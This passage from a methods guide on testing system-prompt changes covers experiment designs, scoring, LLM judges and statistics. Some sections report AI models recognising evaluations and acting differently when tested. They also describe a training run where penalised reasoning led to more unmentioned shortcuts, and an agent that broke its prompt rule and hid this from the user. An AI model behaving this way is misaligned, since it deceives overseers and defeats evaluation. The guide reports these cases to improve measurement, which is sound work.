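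*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks once a day on a range of models in the second half of August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lower on 23 and 26 August. In an earlier trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score had dipped slightly on 27 July, two days before OpenAI announced changes to the model. The researchers suspect that similar changes may explain other fluctuations. But with only one run of each task per day, chance alone can easily reorder two models with similar scores.

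If someone tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Thursday, the measured difference between them will include these swings, whether they come from servers, updates or luck. In an interleaved test, the swings affect both prompts.

#### Variation at temperature zero

A single run isn't enough even at temperature zero, because the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

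The answers differ because rounding changes with the number of requests in a batch. When a batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole list of numbers for one request. When it is small, this would leave many cores idle, so the software may split one list among several cores and then combine their subtotals. That changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding. After Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant code to keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fastest version of this code took 42 seconds on a speed test, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

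A deployer who rents a model can't rewrite the provider's code, so some of the differences between the old and new prompts' replies will come from the servers. Running the old prompt twice on the same saved requests shows how many. If those two runs disagree on 12 of 100 requests, then 13 disagreements between the old and new prompts are little evidence that the new prompt changed the replies.

#### Routing that depends on the prompt

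An interleaved test deals with most of these problems, because an update or a busy server affects both prompts. It doesn't help if the provider chooses a model according to the request. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might do this, but give no evidence of how common it is. A service that sent long prompts to a stronger model would make any long prompt look good.

This would still benefit the shop while it lasted, but it would be a mistake to recommend the wording to someone whose provider has no such rule. A placebo prompt of the same length would help reveal the problem, since it should go to the same model as the real prompt.

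### Why 1,000 runs are still one case

A deployer who runs a model many times still has only one case, which is one model version with its prompt, scaffold and stream of work. A test compares two states of that case. Tschisgale and Wulff describe a model under fixed conditions as a probability distribution over possible replies, from which each reply is a random draw. The deployer can estimate that distribution precisely from 1,000 draws, just as a doctor can estimate one patient's blood pressure precisely from 1,000 readings, but neither can learn from these data how much other cases vary.

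Their own study collected 6,930 replies, all from one version of one model working on one physics problem, so it had thousands of runs but only one case. That is plenty for studying how the score changes over time, but it gives no information about chemistry problems or about Claude.

The choice of requests also matters within a case. If the help-desk team runs ten saved conversations 100 times each, it will know the assistant's failure rate on those ten very accurately, but if seven of them concern late returns, the result will mostly reflect how the assistant handles late returns. The team would learn far more about how the assistant handles the shop's work by running 1,000 different conversations once each.

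An unannounced model update during a test splits it into two cases. In an interleaved test, the team can still fairly check whether the line helped both before and after the update. In an ABAB test, the baseline may come from one model and the intervention from another.

### Whether saved requests represent real work

Saved requests go out of date. A set collected in September won't include customers who want to return Christmas presents in January, and a line in the prompt that works for the September customers may fail for the January ones. The team can add new conversations every month and report results for old and new ones separately.

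It is harder to know whether the model treats a test as real. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each one came from. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would get a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

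Reading the replies will not reliably reveal such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistook real use for a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that can spot a test when asked also act on that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two experiments that edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. The edits changed how often models took covert actions in the experiment by Schoen and colleagues, but had at most small effects on open models' answers in the one by Knecht and colleagues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a third group's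 finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tested this more directly. It measured how far models' own values biased their answers, and found that the bias fell in almost all the models tested when every prompt began with a note saying it was part of an evaluation. Such a note is a much stronger cue than anything a replayed customer message would contain, so the result shows that a model's belief that it is being evaluated can affect its answers, but not that it usually does.

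*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. An alignment assessment is a judgement of whether a model's aims and conduct are what its makers intended.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a comparison of two prompts is still accurate as long as both failure rates shift by the same amount, because the shift cancels in the subtraction. But the shifts may differ. Suppose a new line in the prompt cuts forbidden promises from 30% to 10% with real customers, but only from 4% to 3% in tests, because the model makes fewer of them there. The team would then reject a useful line. A constitution that asks for honesty could have the opposite problem and work mainly when the model detects signs of a test.

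A refund dispute copied from the shop's own records probably looks much less like a test than an invented one with a customer called John Smith and an order numbered 12345. The team can also check how closely the test matches real use by replaying the recorded conversations under the old prompt. If the assistant made forbidden promises in 30% of them when they were live, it should do so at about the same rate in the replay. If the replayed rate is 12%, something about the test differs from real use, whether or not the model has recognised that it is being tested.

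Even a large company's test results can differ from what happens in live use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90% of replies from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol were acceptable, significantly worse than the 97% for the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users. The simulated users were adversarial and the cases deliberately difficult, so both results may be accurate for the conversations they cover. OpenAI says it will keep investigating the difference.

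### Switchback experiments

When a test has to take place in live use, teams usually give each version to half of the users. This fails when the version one user gets affects another user's result. Suppose the team tries a line that makes the assistant pass more refund requests to the shop's two human agents. If half of the customers get this prompt, the agents' queue grows and both groups wait longer, so comparing the groups hides much of the harm.

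A switchback experiment avoids this by giving everyone the same version for a while and then switching everyone. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to test a new way of setting fares. Drivers who get the new fares change their behaviour, which affects the drivers on the old ones, so the company treats the whole city as a single unit. A switchback experiment is an ABAB design on a live platform, with a random order and usually many more switches.

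The main difficulty is carryover. If the queue of refund requests takes two days to clear, the first two days under a new prompt still partly reflect the old one. Bojinov and colleagues use *m* for the number of earlier periods that still affect the current one. With one-day periods and a two-day queue, *m* is 2, and a day is informative only if that day and the two before it all used the same prompt.

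Switching very often leaves few such days. Switching rarely leaves plenty of them but in only a few independent blocks, so an unrelated event during one block can dominate the result. Bojinov and colleagues looked for the schedule with the smallest error in the worst case, assuming only that the results stay within some fixed range. The answer is to toss a fair coin every *m* periods, except that the first and last blocks should each last 2*m*. For a 12-day experiment with *m* = 2, the team would toss the coin on days 1, 5, 7 and 9. One possible outcome is:

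| Days | 1–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New | Old | Old | New |
| Days that count | 3 and 4 | None | 7 and 8 | 11 and 12 |

Some days were less likely to count than others. To correct for this, the team divides each day's result by the probability of the run of prompts that made it count. Day 3's run required one coin toss to come out "new", so its probability is 1/2 and the day's result counts double. Day 7's run required the tosses on days 5 and 7 both to come out "old", so its probability is 1/4 and the day's result counts four times. The team then adds up the weighted results for each prompt, subtracts the old total from the new, and divides by ten, the number of days that had two days before them.

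Suppose the harm measured is the share of customers who give up waiting, which is 30% on every informative day with the new prompt and 10% with the old. The estimate is (8 × 0.30 − 8 × 0.10) ÷ 10, or 16 percentage points, while the true difference is 20. The method is right on average over all 16 possible sequences of coin tosses, but a single short experiment can be far off. Two of the 16 sequences never switch prompts, and if the new prompt ran for all 12 days, the estimate would be 96 points.

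For this reason, switchbacks need many blocks, and a small deployer may prefer to draw from a list of balanced orders, as N-of-1 trials do. The probabilities in the calculation must then come from that list.

Overestimating *m* is safer than underestimating it. In one set of simulations by Bojinov and colleagues, the true effect was 3 and *m* was 2. When the experimenter assumed an *m* of 3, the estimate was still right on average, though its variance was about 50% higher. When the experimenter assumed an *m* of 1, the estimate averaged only 2.

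An experimenter can also use data to help determine *m*, by running two experiments that assume different values and checking whether the estimates disagree. Bojinov and colleagues advise making each experiment more than 100 times as long as the carryover, which means more than 200 days for a two-day queue. Few deployers can wait that long, so the help-desk team would do better to look up how long refund requests stay in the queue and add a day.

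If nothing carries over from one period to the next, *m* is zero and the best schedule is to toss a new coin for every period. When a period is a single conversation, this means choosing a prompt at random for each conversation. The argument against phases is therefore correct for a deployment without carryover, and blocks are useful only when effects carry over.

### Choosing a design

A deployer can go down this table and take the first row that fits.

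| Situation | Design |
|---|---|
| Saved requests reproduce the behaviour, and the team can reset whatever the software remembers | Interleaved offline runs |
| The effect depends on how real users respond, and one user's prompt doesn't affect another user | Per-user randomisation |
| Users share something that the prompt affects, such as a queue, and the team can switch everyone many times | Switchback |
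| The effect appears only in live use, and the team can switch only a few times | ABAB, with the order drawn at random if possible |

The line about quoting the refund policy belongs in the first row. The team can replay hard cases under both prompts and count the forbidden promises the model makes under each.

Per-user randomisation would suit a test of the claim that a warmer tone makes customers more willing to accept a refusal. The software randomly assigns each customer to one of two prompts and keeps them on it, so that the assistant's notes and the customer's habits build up under one condition. The team should then count customers, not messages, because 50 messages from one angry person are not 50 independent results. With 30 regular customers, a shop could detect only a very large effect this way.

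The line that sends more requests to human agents calls for a switchback, because all customers share the queue.

An ABAB design remains useful for a developer who works alone with a coding agent and wants to know whether a context file reduces the time spent correcting the agent's work. It suits this case because there is only one user, the developer's habits take days to adjust, and each real task gets done only once. Each of the four phases could last two weeks to give those habits time to settle. Since a model update could easily arrive during the eight weeks, the developer should also run a few fixed tasks every day with the original context file on a fresh copy of the project. If the results on those tasks suddenly change, the cause lies outside the file. If the file's effects can't be undone, the developer should instead introduce it in several projects at different times.

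## Choosing and scoring the behaviour

All of these designs compare counts, so a team has to decide what to count before running one. "More honest" and "more careful" are too vague, because two people can disagree about whether the same reply was careful. Behaviour analysts write an operational definition, a description of the behaviour specific enough that two scorers working separately would usually mark the same replies.

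### Defining the behaviour

The help-desk team has chosen to count forbidden promises, but some replies are hard to score. "You'll have your money back by Friday" is a promise, while "I'll see what I can do" probably isn't, though a hopeful customer may take it as one. The assistant might also offer a voucher instead of money, or promise a refund and withdraw it two sentences later. The team could settle these cases with a written rule that a reply counts if the customer could quote one sentence from it as a commitment to pay money or credit that the policy forbids, even if the reply later takes it back. Each saved conversation gets one mark, so a promise repeated four times counts as one failure.

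To measure honesty, the team has to pick one kind of dishonesty. It could count replies in which the assistant says it has checked an order when the software's log has no record of a check. It could measure carefulness as the share of quoted passages that appear word for word in the policy, which a short program can calculate without a scorer. These definitions leave out much of what people mean by "honest" and "careful". A prompt that stops false statements about checking orders may leave the assistant just as likely to hide a fee, so the team should claim only that the prompt reduced those statements.

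To test a definition, two people score the same replies separately. Suppose that out of 100 replies, both find a forbidden promise in 25 and neither finds one in 65. Each also marks five replies that the other does not, so each marks 30 in total. They agree on 90% of the replies, but two people who each marked 30 at random would agree on 58% on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.76.

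Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) used this process in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* to score a chatbot that helps young adults reflect on their careers. Two coders scored 40 turns, compared their answers and rewrote the definitions that had caused disagreements. They then independently scored 200 new turns and reached a kappa of at least 0.65 on ten of twelve behaviours.

One of the two exceptions was "challenge". The definition required the chatbot to raise a doubt that the participant had not raised, so asking someone to say more about their own worry didn't count. The coders agreed on 93% of turns, but kappa was only 0.34. Challenges were so rare that the coders could agree on most turns without agreeing on which ones were challenges. A team scoring a rare behaviour should add known examples to the practice batch to test whether its scorers can recognise it.

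### Following the instruction and getting the result

The help-desk team wants the assistant to make fewer forbidden promises, and having it quote the policy is a means to that end. The team needs separate counts of forbidden promises, policy quotations and instances of harm.

| Question | What to count | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant follow the line? | Promises that come after a quoted policy passage | Every reply that promises a refund |
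| Did the result improve? | Forbidden promises | Every hard case |
| What got worse? | Refusals of refunds that the policy allows, unwanted policy quotations, length | Entitled customers and people asking about other things |

The first count is a manipulation check. If forbidden promises stay at 30% even though the assistant quotes the policy every time, quoting doesn't help. But if the assistant ignores the line, the team still doesn't know whether quoting would help, and should try a different wording. The team should run the same check on the old prompt, because if the assistant already quoted the policy in most replies, the new line couldn't have increased quoting much.

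The main comparison has to include every hard case, whether or not the assistant obeyed the line. Counting only the replies that followed the line can make a useless line look good. Suppose there are 100 hard cases with the same mix as before: half are from mildly persistent customers, with whom the assistant fails 10% of the time, and half are from very insistent ones, with whom it fails 50% of the time. The line has no effect on promises, but the assistant quotes the policy to 40 of the mild customers and only ten of the insistent ones. The expected failure rate among those 50 replies is 18%, compared with 30% across all 100 cases.

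Choosing the third count takes the most imagination, because harm can occur where nobody thought to check, as it did with Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code. The help-desk team can start with the customers who are owed a refund.

### An audit of a chatbot against its own prompt

Few deployers check whether a model follows its system prompt in real conversations. A September 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues checked this in 17,930 turns from a randomised trial. Participants spent four days working through career questions, either with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. The researchers ran the trial with students, rewrote the system prompt, then ran it again with a larger national sample. In the larger study, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than the group that wrote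 alone.

| Study | Instruction | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of replies complied |
| Second | End with the scripted steps | 98% of sessions complied |
| Second | Don't automatically validate everything the user says | Praised or reassured in 51.7% of turns |
| Second | Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |
| First | Ask one question at a time | Asked several at once in 39% of turns |
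| First | Collect at least 15 responses | 7% of sessions got that far |

The only rules the chatbot mostly kept were ones a reader could check by counting, but the last two rows show that countable rules can fail too. Compliance also fell during long sessions. Early on, 82% of replies met the length limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did.

The praise figure includes openers as brief as "Great". Without those, the chatbot still praised people in about a third of its turns, about equally often whether they were exploring options, describing a setback or typing a few words. More than half of the participants never received a challenge.

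Comparing the two prompts suggests that some of the wording had an effect. Praise fell from 84% of turns under the first prompt's mild caution to 52% under the second prompt's firmer one. Challenges stayed at about 1%, although only the second prompt asked for them. Nepal and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, because the participants changed along with the prompt. The second group was nearly five years older on average and came from across the United States, and older people with firmer plans might receive less praise from any chatbot. The same caution applies to the unchanged rate of challenges, although Nepal and colleagues call it the cleanest evidence in their paper. Replaying one set of saved messages under both prompts would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the participants.

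A low compliance rate also doesn't show that a rule had no effect. The chatbot praised people in half its turns despite the instruction, but it might have praised them much more often without it. To find out, a tester would have to remove that one sentence and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

The audit also shows why testers should measure whether a model follows an instruction separately from whether results improve. The chatbot broke the rule about praise, but the amount of praise people received predicted none of the outcomes. It did follow its script for getting each participant to choose a goal, an obstacle and a set of steps, and it usually asked again when people hesitated. The people it asked most often ended with the most doubt about their plans, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. This was the only one of 32 such associations to survive correction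 for multiple tests. It may not be causal, because indecisive people would get more repeated requests and might end up more doubtful anyway.

Nepal and colleagues recommend that prompt writers replace descriptions of manner with rules that someone can check in a transcript. "Do not be overly agreeable" could become a limit of one praising phrase per reply, with none in a reply that asks for a decision. They say that somebody will notice when a model breaks such a rule, but they don't promise that models will follow these rules more often.

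### Why the model's own account is a poor measure

A prompt can change what a model writes about its conduct without changing the conduct. The easiest ways to score a reply are to ask the assistant whether it followed the policy or to read the reasoning it wrote before answering, but both rely on the tested model's own account, so the scores can be wrong.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means passing a task's checks without doing what the task intended. During the run, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

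According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. Anyone who counted only the model's remarks about shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run after Google had stopped making the reasoning visible, such remarks stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

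This small training run, separate from any released model, shows that a model's remarks about a behaviour and the behaviour itself can move in opposite directions. Because the run involved training rather than prompting, it doesn't show that a line such as "Never take shortcuts" would have the same effect.

A forum report, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes a similar gap in an agent that its developer controlled only by prompt. After a tool returned something unexpected, the agent broke an explicit rule in its system prompt and concealed this from the user, even though it had mentioned both the rule and a safe way to refuse in its written reasoning. A single case can't show how common this is, but a deployer who relied on the agent's own account to score the reply would have marked it as obedient.

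Recording what the model did is safer. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built coding tasks with ways to cheat that software can detect without a person or model having to interpret anything, then used them to test whether prompts reduce cheating. The help-desk team can similarly look for promises in the replies and for refunds in the test copy of the payment system. The assistant's explanations may still suggest what to look into next.

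### Scoring by another model

Some behaviours can only be scored by reading each reply, and reading 800 by hand takes days. Many teams have a second language model score the replies instead, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested four models on three scoring tasks from experimental economics. One task, sorting chat messages into promises and empty talk, is close to the help desk's problem. The models received the instructions researchers had written for human scorers, with definitions and context, and agreed with the human labels 82% to 88% of the time. Changes in formatting and wording had no consistent effect, and letting the models reason first didn't reliably help. A team that has written a good definition for people can probably paste it into the judge's prompt almost unchanged.

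Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the study used only messages on which two human scorers had agreed, which removes the hardest cases. Nepal and colleagues also left out disagreements when they tested models for their audit, excluding between 4% and 14% of turns for most behaviours. But they set a strict condition before looking at any scores. A model could score a behaviour only if it agreed with the human answers nearly as well as the two people had agreed with each other. A mid-priced model passed for ten of the twelve behaviours, and the other two, challenge and insight, needed a more capable model.

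#### Known biases

Judges often favour longer answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o chose the longer answer 248 times when people had preferred the shorter one, and made the opposite mistake 171 times. Most of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) also preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose correctly when one answer was shorter because it had lost part of its content.

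*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists other biases, including a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, for output from the judge's own model family, and for a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The preference for confidence is a problem for anyone testing a prompt that asks for more caution. Randomising the order of the answers helps with the first bias, and using a judge from another company helps with the second. The help-desk team avoids the order problem by showing the judge one reply at a time and asking whether it contains a forbidden promise.

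#### How errors shrink an effect

A judge can miss a forbidden promise or see one that isn't there. Its sensitivity is the share of real forbidden promises that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true rate of forbidden promises is *p*, the judge flags some of the replies that contain one and some of those that don't:

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

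Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives the form that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p* + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the same under both prompts, so it disappears when the team subtracts one rate from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

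If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the true rate of forbidden promises falls from 30% to 20%, the measured rate falls from 31% to 24%. The true drop of 10 points is measured as 7 because the judge's errors multiply the difference by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The measured rate for the old prompt is off by only one point, so a team that checked only that rate would not notice that the judge understates the drop by nearly a third.

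If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 0.7. To estimate those rates, people have to score some of the same replies. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 that flags 30% of replies, it takes about 200 human-scored examples to estimate a single rate to within an interval 10 points wide, however many replies the judge scores.

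#### When the judge errs differently under each prompt

The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors under both prompts. If it doesn't, the result can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the new line makes replies longer and fills them with policy quotations, but leaves the rate of forbidden promises at 30%. The longer replies look more careful, so the judge misses more of the promises, and its sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. It will report a rate of 31% under the old prompt and 22% under the new one, an apparent improvement of 9 points even though the true rate is unchanged.

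Now suppose the line works, cutting the true rate from 30% to 10%, but the judge often misclassifies quotations about refunds as promises, so its specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The measured rate will then rise from 31% to 35%, and the team will discard an effective line.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge model, Mistral Large, scored it as 12.7 points less accurate. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on Qwen's answers, which is poor, and to 1.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points. Two models' answers may differ more than one model's answers under two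 prompts, but a long constitution can change a model's style a great deal.

The help-desk team should therefore have people score a random sample of replies from each prompt, without knowing which prompt produced each reply, and work out the judge's error rates for each prompt separately. If the rates clearly differ, correcting each prompt's scores separately may help, but Fiedler found that such corrections could leave very wide intervals or overstate the difference when the judge was this weak. In that case, the team would do better to score the replies by hand.

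### Choosing the test items

Even a perfect scorer will find no improvement on requests that the assistant already handles correctly every time. Suppose the team runs each of its 200 saved hard cases ten times under the old prompt. In 110 cases the assistant never makes a forbidden promise. These cases are at the ceiling, so no new line can improve the result. In another 20 it always makes one, and few lines will help with these cases, which are at the floor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at the ceiling in İşcan's test of the Popperian prompt.

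Any improvement will probably come from the 70 cases in between. If the line lowers their failure rate by 30 points and changes nothing else, the average failure rate over all 200 falls by 10.5 points. Testing only the 70 makes the effect easier to detect, but the smaller figure describes the shop's hard cases, so the team should report both. The team also needs to test some of the ceiling cases, because any harm from the line would be easiest to see there.

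Choosing cases because they failed can also reintroduce regression to the mean. If every case had a 30% chance of failing on each run and the team kept only those that failed in one trial run, their failure rate would drop from 100% to about 30% on the next run with no change to the prompt. The team should use one set of runs to choose the cases and fresh runs, under both prompts, to measure the effect.

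The team should draw the test conversations at random from the shop's real ones. Staff tend to remember the strangest or angriest conversations, and a prompt line that works well in those may do little for ordinary disputes. The sample should also include entitled customers and people with other questions, roughly as often as the shop gets them, so that the team can estimate how many customers any side effect would affect.

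Some of these conversations have to stay unread while the team writes its prompt. People usually write a line after studying particular failures, and the wording may fit those failures better than later ones. For example, a line about opened headphones will do well on the three headphone complaints that led to it. Before anyone starts writing, the team could randomly set aside 140 of the 200 cases for testing and use the other 60 to try out wordings. Conversations with the same customer should stay in the same group, or the test set will contain near copies of what the team has already read.

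The judge's prompt also needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to write it. Nepal and colleagues tested their judge models only on turns that had not served as examples in the models' instructions. If the help-desk team opens its 140 cases, sees the line fail and rewrites it, the team would need new cases to test the next version, because the old ones informed the rewrite. The shop collects 20 new cases a week.

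## Calculating whether the difference is more than chance

Suppose the help-desk team runs each of its 140 reserved hard cases once under the old prompt and once with the line about quoting the refund policy. The assistant makes 42 forbidden promises under the old prompt (30%) and 28 with the line (20%). A drop this large could happen by chance even if the line had no effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large in that case, and by convention people look for a p-value below 0.05.

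### What counts as one observation

The team has 280 replies but only 140 observations, because each case gives one comparison between the prompts. In a live test, an observation is whatever the software randomly assigned to a prompt, such as a customer or a day. Replies to the same customer or on the same day tend to resemble each other, so counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

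People often make this mistake with repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. As an estimate of how a model would do on new problems, a confidence interval that treats the 495 runs under one prompt as independent is about half as wide as it should be. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating a problem added little information about how the model would do on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

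If someone cares only about those 99 problems, the same interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. Deployers nearly always want to know about future customers, so they have to treat the cases as a sample.

### More cases or more repeats

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought together the standard formulas for testing language models, and later work mostly builds on them. When every case runs *k* times under each prompt, the variance of the average difference is:

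(σ_d² + 2σ_w²/k) / n

Here *n* is the number of cases. The run-to-run variance, σ_w², measures how much the score changes when the same case runs again under the same prompt. The variance of the effect, σ_d², measures how much the line's true effect differs from case to case. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result.

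The team can estimate both variances from its 200 saved cases. As in the earlier example, the line lowers the failure rate by 30 points in 35% of them, from about 57% to 27%, and changes nothing in the rest, which either always fail or never fail. The average effect is 10.5 points, so σ_d² is 0.35 × 0.30² − 0.105², or about 0.020. A reply that fails with probability *p* has a run-to-run variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging this variance over all the cases and both prompts gives a σ_w² of about 0.077.

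| Cases | Runs of each case per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 140 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 140 | Unlimited | 1.2 points |
| 1,400 | 1 | 1.1 points |

With one run per prompt, the drop of 10 points has a confidence interval from about 3 to 17 points. Ten times as many cases would give a smaller standard error than any number of repeats on the original 140, because repeats average out only the variation between runs, while new cases also average out the variation between cases.

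But the shop gets only 20 hard cases a week, so collecting another 1,260 would take 63 weeks. Running the existing 140 ten times each might take an hour and would cut the standard error by more than half.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much repeats help. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models on the same questions and finds that repeats could make the comparisons far more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, a typical model that gets half of them right needs a lead of 11 points for statistical significance if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Pairing the answers by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging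 over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Both results can be right, because most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from some problems being harder than others, and repeats can't reduce that. When two models or prompts are tested on the same problems, much of the difference in difficulty cancels out, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from run-to-run variation, which more repeats can reduce. In the help-desk example, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around the old prompt's failure rate by 23%, but the interval around the difference between the prompts by 66%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar gain. In its simulations with 17 tasks, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

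Repeated answers are more alike at low temperatures, such as the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used. On one coding test, Wang found that scores varied mainly between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and mainly between runs at 0.8. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because a case that fails 57% of the time might then fail every time, and the team would be measuring a different behaviour.

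Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of repeats on a fixed budget. Adapted to a comparison of two prompts, it is:

k = √((2σ_w²/σ_d²) × (cost of a new case ÷ cost of one run under both prompts))

At the help desk, 2σ_w²/σ_d² is about 7.6. If finding and checking a new case takes as much effort as ten runs under both prompts, the best number of repeats is √(10 × 7.6), or about nine. If new cases take no effort beyond the runs, the team should run each case once. Two or three runs per case in a pilot are enough for a rough estimate of the variances.

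Other work on budgets also favours using new cases first. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of questions caused 80% of the variance on a general-knowledge test, so it was best to use all the available questions before varying the wording of the prompt. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats only some tasks and uses the disagreements between runs to limit the estimated error. With 1,100 outputs per model, this narrowed the confidence intervals by a median of 31% compared with picking runs at random.

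### Tests that swap the labels

The simplest test of the 140 cases ignores those that came out the same way under both prompts. The assistant failed 22 cases under both prompts and handled 92 correctly under both. Of the other 26, it failed 20 only under the old prompt and 6 only with the new line. If the line does nothing, each of these 26 cases was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A split of 20 to 6 or more lopsided, in either direction, happens in 0.9% of sets of 26 tosses, so p = 0.009.

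A randomisation test applies the same idea to a live experiment. Suppose a larger shop, with about 40 hard cases a day, tests the line for 16 days. It divides the days into eight two-day blocks and tosses a coin before each block to decide which day gets the line. Eight tosses can produce 2⁸, or 256, different schedules.

Suppose the day with the line has fewer forbidden promises than the day without it in all eight blocks. The differences are 8, 7, 9, 6, 10, 5, 8 and 1, which add up to 54. If the line does nothing, each day's count would have been the same under any schedule, so the shop keeps the counts and recalculates the total for all 256 possible schedules. The real schedule gives 54, its exact opposite gives −54, and every other schedule gives a total closer to zero. The two-sided p-value, which counts both directions, is therefore 2/256, or about 0.008.

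The test also works when the blocks don't all favour the same prompt. If the last block had favoured the old prompt by one promise, the total would have been 52. Four of the 256 schedules would give a total of at least 52 in either direction, so p would be 0.016.

Manolov and Onghena (2023), in *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments*, credit Edgington with first suggesting randomisation tests for single cases. These tests don't assume the data follow a particular distribution, but the experimenter must have drawn the schedule at random and chosen what to calculate before seeing the results. The tests may also miss small effects.

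An experiment with only a few phases can't reach a small p-value. With two phases under each prompt, there are six possible orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. Even if the line eliminates every forbidden promise, the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Drawing the order only from ABBA and BAAB gives better protection against a steady trend, but raises the smallest p-value to 1/2. Six phases, split evenly between the prompts, have 20 possible orders, which is just enough to reach 0.05, and eight have 70.

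A team that can switch only three times can randomise the dates of the switches instead. In a 16-day ABAB test with at least three days per phase, the minimums take up 12 days, and the team can divide the other four among the phases in 35 ways. It picks one of these schedules at random and follows it. If the improvement calculated from the results is larger under the real schedule than under any of the other 34, the one-sided p-value is 1/35, or 0.03. Levin (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, adds that random dates also prevent bias in deciding when to switch.

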